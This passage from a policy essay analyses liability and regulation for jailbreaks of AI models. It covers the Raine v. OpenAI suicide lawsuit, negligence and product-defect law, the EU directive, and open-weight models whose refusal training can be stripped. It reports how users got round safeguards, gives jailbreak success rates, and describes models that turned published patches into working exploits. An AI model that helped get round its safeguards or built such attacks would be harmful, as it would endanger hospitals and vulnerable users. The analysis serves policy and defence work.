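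More precise rules would become outdated quickly. A law that required a particular kind of classifier, for example, could force companies to maintain it after it became obsolete. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. They recommended reviewing the Code about every two years, while Anthropic replaced Fable 5 in about three months.

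Compliance also costs money that a company could spend on better safeguards. An engineer who spends a month on reports for Brussels, Sacramento and Albany can't spend that month working on classifiers. This is a minor expense for OpenAI but could be a serious one for a developer with 30 employees. The revenue threshold in SB 53 is a sensible response, though it means a small company has lighter duties even if its model is dangerous. The Code instead allows small companies to comply in simpler ways.

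Statutes would go out of date less quickly if legislators put only the lasting duties in them, such as testing before release, admitting outside evaluators, reporting serious jailbreaks and giving companies a right of appeal. A regulator could then set the required level of resistance and revise it every few months. It would need staff who can jailbreak models themselves, because otherwise only the companies would know how to measure that resistance. The people who led the Code's drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people for this kind of work.

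## Liability when a user gets round a safeguard

Fines under these statutes go to governments, so people harmed by a jailbroken model usually have to sue for compensation. A court then has to decide how much it matters that somebody deliberately got round a safeguard. The thief who attacked the hospital would be liable too, but he may be impossible to find or have no money, so victims seek compensation from the companies.

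### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), this was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI, though a judge had already let most of a similar case against another chatbot company, Character.AI, go ahead.

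The parents argue that the safeguards were defective. They allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that until May 2024 OpenAI's rules required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss suicide, and that OpenAI then told it to keep talking, offer support and suggest places to get help. In February 2025 OpenAI took self-harm off its list of content that the model must always refuse, though the rules still barred the model from encouraging it. The parents also say that OpenAI's automatic monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted his family.

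They also criticise the testing. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single question, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it in longer conversations. On the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. If the safeguards failed only because the conversations were long, this was a failure in ordinary use and not a jailbreak.

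OpenAI describes something closer to a jailbreak. In its answer of 25 November 2025, it argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safety filters by disguising his intentions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. PolitiFact notes that the terms prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT caused the death, saying that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the family had quoted selectively from the chats.

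If the family's figures are right, the argument about disguise is weaker, because OpenAI's own monitoring flagged many of the messages even if the disguise misled the model. The family also accuses OpenAI of failing to warn people how easily users could get round its protections, and evidence that a teenager did so might help to prove that. However, the flags do not establish what the product should have done next, and OpenAI's argument about causation could defeat the family's claim even if the safeguards were poor.

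The case has moved slowly. In early 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court grouped it with similar suits so that one court could handle their shared questions. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that he paused the suits until a trial judge was assigned. It counts 12 suits, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more in October and expected them to join the group. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT's safeguards were defective or whether getting round them excuses OpenAI.

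A federal court might rule on similar questions first. In April a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit over two deaths, because the state cases would not resolve all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly for claiming without good reason that its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix report that the attorneys general also described some guardrails in their complaints as easy to get around. A user's jailbreak is a poor defence to this kind of lawsuit, because the company chose what to say about its products' safety.

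### Negligence and defective design

A company is negligent if it owes somebody a duty of care, fails to take reasonable care, and so causes harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a rule of thumb for reasonable care, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. By this rule, a developer is careless if it leaves out a $1 million classifier that would prevent $5 million of expected harm.

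Under this approach, a developer's liability depends less on the jailbreak itself than on how hard it was to find and what the developer did about it. A developer that learned of a jailbreak and ignored it for a month would be in a worse position than one that had never heard of it.

Matching the industry's usual safeguards helps but is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

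In a claim for defective design, the court judges the product instead of the company's conduct. California has two tests, and the Raines say GPT-4o fails both. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or foreseeable way, or if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. The maker has to prove that the benefits were greater once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, under a 1978 decision of the state's supreme court.

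Ordinary consumers probably expect a safeguard to work when a question is reworded, but not to withstand a week of attack by experts. The second test is more demanding for both sides, because a stronger safeguard would also have blocked harmless requests, and the court has to weigh that drawback against the added protection.

The Raines respond that a safer design already existed, since OpenAI made its models firmly refuse to reproduce copyrighted text. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a suit in which another family makes the same comparison about medical advice. The comparison shows that OpenAI knew how to build a firm refusal, but it doesn't show that a firm refusal would have been better in these cases. Someone who can't get song lyrics loses little, whereas someone in distress may need a conversation, and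 a worried parent may need information. The families' case would be stronger if they compared GPT-4o with a model that refused to give dangerous details but kept directing the person towards help.

All of this assumes that a chatbot is a product. Product liability law generally does not cover services, and OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The judge in the Character.AI case treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. A safety classifier is such a feature, so the same reasoning should apply fairly well to claims about jailbreaks. If courts disagree, the families can still sue for negligence.

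### Foreseeable misuse

A manufacturer must design for foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. A chair maker, for example, has to expect that people will stand on chairs to change light bulbs.

Jailbreaks are about as foreseeable as misuse can be, since developers pay people to attempt them and publish the results. Terms of use that forbid getting round the safeguards are also evidence that the company expected somebody to try. In California, misuse defeats a product liability claim completely only if it was the sole cause of the harm and was so extraordinary that the maker could not have foreseen it.

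The user's conduct can still reduce what the company pays. If a jury values an injury at $1 million and puts 30% of the fault on the injured user, the user gets $700,000. A jury would probably put more fault on a security expert who spent a week defeating a safeguard than on a child who reworded a question. The hospital in the earlier example never used the model or agreed to any terms, so a court could not reduce the hospital's compensation because of the thief's jailbreak.

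California law bars AI companies from arguing that a chatbot caused harm autonomously. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) describes a suit over a fatal overdose that cites this law. A developer can still argue that a user's jailbreak caused the harm, because the law does not stop companies from blaming a person.

### When a third party commits the crime

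Courts often hold that someone else's deliberate crime breaks the link between a company's carelessness and the harm. The main exception is for crimes that the company was supposed to guard against. If a hotel leaves a bedroom lock broken and a burglar walks in, the hotel cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar, because the lock is there to keep burglars out. A classifier that blocks cyberattacks is also there to stop criminals, so a user's crime should not automatically excuse the developer.

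OpenAI is testing the limits of this exception in Florida. Families and survivors of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University have sued the company over the gunman's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

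OpenAI's argument about information has some support in older law. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who became seriously ill after relying on its mushroom guide. The argument is strongest when a model repeats information available in any library, and much weaker when a jailbroken model writes a working attack on a particular hospital's software, which is closer to supplying a tool than to publishing a book.

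Another dispute is about what a developer must do when its monitoring reveals a threat. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in suits over a mass shooting in Canada, told a California federal court that it should not have the duty psychotherapists have to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats. If courts impose this duty on developers that notice threats, a developer could reduce its liability by monitoring less, but without any such duty, it could see an attack coming and do nothing without being liable. Requiring developers to monitor the most dangerous uses and act on clear warnings would avoid both problems, but it would mean more surveillance of honest users.

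### The party that can prevent harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent it most cheaply, pay for the harm. That party then has a reason to take the cheapest effective precaution.

Suppose jailbreaks of a product are expected to cause $40 million of harm. The developer can halve that harm by spending $6 million on a better classifier. The deployer can halve whatever harm remains by spending $2 million on checking its customers.

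| Who acts | Cost of prevention | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $40m | $40m |
| Developer only | $6m | $20m | $26m |
| Deployer only | $2m | $20m | $22m |
| Both | $8m | $10m | $18m |

The deployer is the least-cost avoider, because it gets the same reduction as the developer for a third of the price. But the total cost is $18 million when the developer buys its classifier and the deployer checks its customers. If the law makes the deployer pay for everything, the developer has no reason to buy the classifier, and the total rises to $22 million. If the developer pays for everything, the deployer has no reason to check its customers, and the total rises to $26 million.

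Splitting the cost of the harm equally does not solve this. Once the deployer has acted, the classifier would prevent another $10 million of harm, but the developer would save only its half, $5 million, which is less than the classifier's $6 million cost. The developer has to bear more than 60% of the harm to gain from buying the classifier, and the deployer has to bear more than 20% to gain from spending $2 million on its own checks. A split of 70% to the developer and 30% to the deployer would get both to act, even though the deployer's precaution is cheaper.

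The companies could also solve the problem by contract. A deployer that had to pay for all the harm would gain $4 million by paying the developer to install the classifier. This might work for a large bank, but a thousand small firms would each prefer that somebody else pay.

A negligence rule can get both companies to take precautions without assigning each a percentage of the liability, if the court holds each liable for skipping its own worthwhile precaution. But the court has to estimate what each precaution would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented, years later and from evidence that the companies mostly control. If both companies have been careful, neither is liable, and the hospital bears the remaining $10 million of harm.

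### How software makers avoided liability

Makers of ordinary software have mostly avoided paying for harm caused by flaws in their products by limiting their liability in contracts. In *Mortenson v. Timberline*, a Washington case decided in 2000, a construction company used a program with a known bug to prepare a bid, which came out $1.95 million too low. The licence limited the software maker's liability to the price of the program, and the court enforced that limit.

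Contracts like this do not bind the hospital, which signed nothing. But American courts usually refuse to make a negligent company pay strangers for purely financial losses, so a patient injured when the computers failed would have a better claim than a hospital that lost a week's income.

The Biden administration's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* of March 2023 called for a law that would stop software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract, and would set higher standards of care for software in some high-risk uses. Companies that developed software securely would get some protection from lawsuits.

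Congress has not passed such a law. In 2024 the White House's cyber office brought legal scholars together to discuss the subject, but they disagreed about what standard to set. In January 2025 President Biden instead ordered that companies selling software to the government submit proof that they had developed it securely, but President Trump removed that requirement in June. Industries get used to contracts that protect them, and the rules become harder to change once thousands of businesses have set their prices on that basis. AI chatbots are new enough that courts and legislatures can still act before this happens.

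### The European directive

The EU has gone further than America. Its new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which should mostly end the dispute in Europe over whether software is a product or a service. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Fable 5 went on sale before then, so the new rules don't cover it unless a later change to the model is substantial enough to count as a new product.

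Under the directive, an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's preamble says this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the predictable behaviour of children. A company in a case like the Raines' would therefore find it hard to rely on its terms of use, and the directive forbids contracts that exclude liability to the injured person.

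Under the provisions relevant to jailbreaks, a company's liability is not reduced when a third party's act contributed to the damage, though it can be reduced if the injured person was at fault. A company that still controls its software cannot avoid liability by arguing that a defect appeared after the sale if a missing security update caused it. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

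A company can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers will probably make this argument about new jailbreaks. Their opponents will answer that everyone knew undiscovered jailbreaks existed, and courts will have to decide whether knowing that counts as being able to discover a particular one.

The directive divides liability sensibly between companies that supply a product. The firm that sells the code checker is its manufacturer, and Anthropic supplies a component. If the component is defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either company, and the two then divide the cost between themselves, so both have a reason to take precautions. But a dental practice that only uses a finished assistant is usually not liable under the directive, even if it gave the assistant too many permissions.

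The directive also lets only individuals claim, so a patient could use it but the hospital could not. It covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed something similar for the United States in September 2025. Their AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, states and the federal government sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. It would also restrict contracts in which developers limit their liability to deployers. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

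The bill is much more lenient toward deployers. A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer mainly when it substantially modified the system, or intentionally misused it, and so caused harm. This protects a dental practice that cannot inspect the model it rents. But a deployer that changes nothing and carelessly admits every customer might owe nothing unless state law made it pay. In the invented example, that outcome costs $26 million, the most of the three in which anybody acts. The bill would work better if it also made deployers liable for careless decisions about permissions and customers.

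### Safe harbours, insurance and strict liability

A safe harbour protects a company from some lawsuits if it has met a set standard. Ohio has had one since 2018 for businesses that suffer a data breach despite following a recognised security framework. With a safe harbour for AI, a developer would know in advance how much testing is enough, which is not clear from the Fable 5 dispute or the phrase "reasonable care".

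The main objection is that a developer has little reason to do more than the standard requires, and the standard may be out of date within months. The hospital would then get no compensation because the developer had passed an obsolete test. Legislators could reduce this problem by ending the protection when a developer leaves a reported jailbreak unfixed for too long. They could also treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care instead of a complete defence.

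Compulsory insurance would ensure there is money to pay victims. A start-up with 30 employees could cause $500 million of harm and go bankrupt, so the threat of a lawsuit for that amount deters it no more than the threat of losing everything it has. Insurers may also improve safety. In the nineteenth century, companies that insured steam boilers sent engineers to inspect them, because every explosion cost the insurer money.

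Boiler insurers had many separate explosions to learn from, whereas insurers today know little about how often jailbreaks cause serious harm. A single universal jailbreak could also affect hundreds of insured companies in the same week. Insurers may therefore charge far too much or exclude the largest losses, which victims most need covered. Some American insurers have started to exclude generative AI from ordinary business policies. A government could cover losses above a fixed amount, as the United States does for terrorism, but taxpayers would then bear part of the developers' risk.

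Under strict liability, a developer would pay for harm from jailbreaks however careful it had been. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued for this approach to dangerous AI. It would spare judges from deciding how many hours a safeguard should have withstood attack. The developer, which knows most about its model, would compare the cost of each precaution with the harm it expected to pay for. A victim such as a hospital would also recover its losses even when everyone had been careful.

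But the developer would pay for all the harm while receiving only part of the benefit. If Fable 5 helps a volunteer repair a free program that ten thousand hospitals use, Anthropic earns a few dollars from the volunteer and nothing from the hospitals. The developer might therefore keep a useful model off the market or block so many requests that defenders stop using it. It might also have to pay for attacks that the thief could have carried out with another tool.

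Courts could limit strict liability to the harm that the jailbreak added, which is close to capability gain on the severity scale. The developer should then have to prove what the thief could have done without the model, because, unlike the hospital, it can test its model against others.

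## Open-weight models, whose safeguards their makers cannot maintain

If Fable 5 refuses to help a thief, the thief can download another model. In August 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. The Straits Times reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* that, in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic had kept from the public in April. A court can order Z.ai to pay for the harm, but Z.ai cannot fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

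### What a developer gives up

When Anthropic heard about Amazon's jailbreak, it trained a new classifier and ran it on every request to Fable 5. Z.ai can do the same on its own website. It can also publish a safer version of GLM-5.3, but a thief who has saved the old version has no reason to switch. Z.ai cannot see his requests, and he has no account for it to close. The main safeguard in the downloaded model is its training to refuse, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily.

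This loss of control also has advantages. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and no company or government can take the model away overnight, as happened to Fable 5's customers in June. But the hospital then has to do work that a developer or cloud host would otherwise share. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring and testing among these jobs.

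### Tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the result doesn't reflect any filters on DeepSeek's own service. The American group included OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, so part of the difference probably came from how much effort each developer put into training its models to refuse, rather than from open weights alone.

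Newer Chinese models refuse more, at least when a request sounds criminal. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose and tried them with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused most of them, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused any of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building an exploit for a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Its refusals seem to depend more on whether the user states a bad intention than on whether the work is dangerous. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did.

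CAISI ran the American models with their classifiers on and GLM-5.2 without any, because somebody who runs GLM-5.2 at home would have none. This is a fair comparison of what attackers face, but it still makes GLM-5.2 look safer than it is, because CAISI left the model's refusal training in place and an attacker could remove it.

The next two leading Chinese models were more capable and no better protected against this kind of misuse. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be harder to attack.

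Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, and that the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the testing firm Irregular reached a similar conclusion. The Straits Times reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks Irregular gave it.

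### How far open models trail closed ones

The research group Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in overall ability. Estimates for cybersecurity vary more:

| Who estimated it | What they compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
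| AISI, summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 on simulated attacks on whole networks | Just under 7 months |
| NIST, as reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |

NIST and Epoch AI disagree about the same model, so the exact number of months is unreliable. AISI considers its network result weaker evidence than its result on short tasks, because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also found that the gap was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and has since narrowed.

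If AISI's range of four to seven months applied to Fable 5, an open-weight model would match its hacking ability between October 2026 and January 2027. This estimate is rough, because AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in spring 2026. Once an open-weight model catches up, a jailbreak of Fable 5 would give an attacker little that he could not get by downloading that model. In June, Anthropic was already arguing that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the flaws in Amazon's report.

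A closed developer's safeguards therefore buy time, which protects the hospital only if somebody uses it to repair the hospital's systems.

### The case for repairing vulnerable systems

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue more generally that controlling which models people build and release becomes harder as the number of developers grows, so society should also reduce the harm a capability can do once it has spread. In their framework, society can make a harmful use less likely, defend against it while it is happening, or repair the damage afterwards. For the hospital, this could mean fixing flaws, detecting intruders and keeping backups.

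Software makers, the organisations that run the software, and government have to do most of this work, because an AI developer cannot install an update on a hospital's server. The work also protects against every attacker, including an intelligence service that has trained its own model.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting early access to Mythos Preview. That was about as many as it had fixed in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

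But a repair can put users at risk until they install it, because attackers can use it to find the flaw. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox repairs, and the model built eight working exploits. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 repairs to Windows, whose source code is private. Open-weight models can now do some of this too. Firefox's developers publish repairs in its public code before users receive them. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

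Software makers therefore need to deliver repairs sooner after publishing them, and operators need to install them within days. Small hospitals will need extra staff for this, since the federal clearinghouse for software flaws can send repairs but cannot install them. Paying for these staff would be a good use of public money, because an attack that closes one hospital sends its patients to others.

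It may seem unfair to make hospitals deal with a danger that AI companies created. Congress could fund repairs through a levy on developers, though a levy on American companies alone would not apply to Z.ai.

The argument for resilience is weaker outside cybersecurity. A software maker can sometimes repair a flaw in a day, but it takes much longer to develop a vaccine and give it to a whole population. Safeguards against biological misuse therefore have to last longer.

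### What closed developers' safeguards still achieve

Safeguards on closed models are still useful. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers would have had it while Mozilla was still fixing those 423 bugs.

Many attackers also use the easiest tool that works. Within days of GLM-5.2's release, hackers in Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). This suggests they will choose an open model over a well-protected closed one. If so, safeguards on Fable 5 push them towards models several months behind, which helps defenders a little.

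There is some evidence of real harm, but not much. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who wrote that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the GLM-5.3 model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. But the model's weights had been public for only a little over a month, and victims rarely learn which model an attacker used. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that later in October the security firm CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

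The makers of open models can still do a lot before they publish. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also warned organisations about flaws in their systems. The delay was sensible, but the later test results suggest the stronger controls achieved little. In November, Ding and Anderson reported that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive abilities of their newest models before release, and that Alibaba had released its latest Qwen model without publishing the weights.

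Developers can reduce such abilities by removing dangerous material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons. Their models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of text, but could still use dangerous information in the prompt. Filtering is probably harder for hacking, because a model learns about flaws from the same code it learns to program from. Xiaojian Li of the safety firm Fangcun AI told Ding and Anderson that removing this material is a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, but "it's not perfect".

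### Duties for hosts and for people who modify models

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. That is far more than the memory of a home computer, so most thieves would have to run the model on somebody else's machines, where the hosting companies have a chance to stop them.

A company that sells access to Moonshot's Kimi K3 can run a classifier, keep records and close accounts, much as happens with Fable 5 on AWS. The law should require such companies to do this for open-weight models that are good enough at hacking, because Moonshot cannot do it on other companies' servers. A company that only rents out servers usually can't see what its customers ask a model, and requiring it to look would expose every customer's data. It could instead verify the identity of anyone who rents enough computing power to run the largest models. These duties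 would not stop an intelligence service with its own data centre or a thief who finds a careless host abroad.

Websites that distribute weights have less control. They can remove a version whose safeguards somebody has stripped out, but copies will remain elsewhere. Removal still makes the model harder for a casual criminal to find, and it takes the website little effort.

People who modify a model can do more harm than hosts, because a single person can remove a model's refusals and publish the result for everyone. The EU's computing threshold for modifiers would almost never cover this person. A better rule would depend on what the modification does. It could require anyone who publishes a modified version of a highly capable model to test whether it still refuses dangerous requests, and hold them responsible if they removed the refusals on purpose. The rule would need an exception for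 researchers who share modified versions privately, because some safety research requires changing the weights.

### Rules that bind only American closed models

The White House's August framework reportedly does not cover open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives two views of how dangerous these models are. Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, and his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, replies that hospitals cannot change tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can. Both are probably right, which is a reason to give defenders good models early and to be careful about which weights become public.

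A rule that applied only to American developers of closed models could also push honest customers towards models with weaker safeguards. A security engineer whose requests Fable 5 keeps refusing could switch to Kimi K3. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), published by The Wire China, reports that Kimi K3 overtook Fable 5 on a popular ranking for one kind of programming within a day of Kimi K3's release. Switching models might also save her money, since AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. American developers would lose sales, and the public would be little safer.

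Closed developers have an interest in exaggerating this danger, because they can cite it against any rule they dislike. The best closed models are still much better at hacking than open-weight models, and most customers never trigger a cyber classifier. A rule that only required developers to report serious jailbreaks would probably drive away very few customers.

An article in Just Security proposes a single set of tests for all models, whether open or closed, American or foreign. NIST could write the tests but could not make them binding. Congress could require American hosts and government suppliers to use only models that pass. That requirement would give Moonshot and Z.ai a commercial reason to improve their safeguards, although anyone could still download a model that failed. It would also treat a Chinese open model and an American closed one alike when they compete for the same customer.

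The US government may not have to act alone. Ding and Anderson report that President Xi encouraged open-source AI in July, but that in October China's commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The draft could also restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" language models. Models already published would stay available, but if China adopts and enforces the draft, hospitals outside China may get more than four to seven months to prepare for the next model like Mythos.
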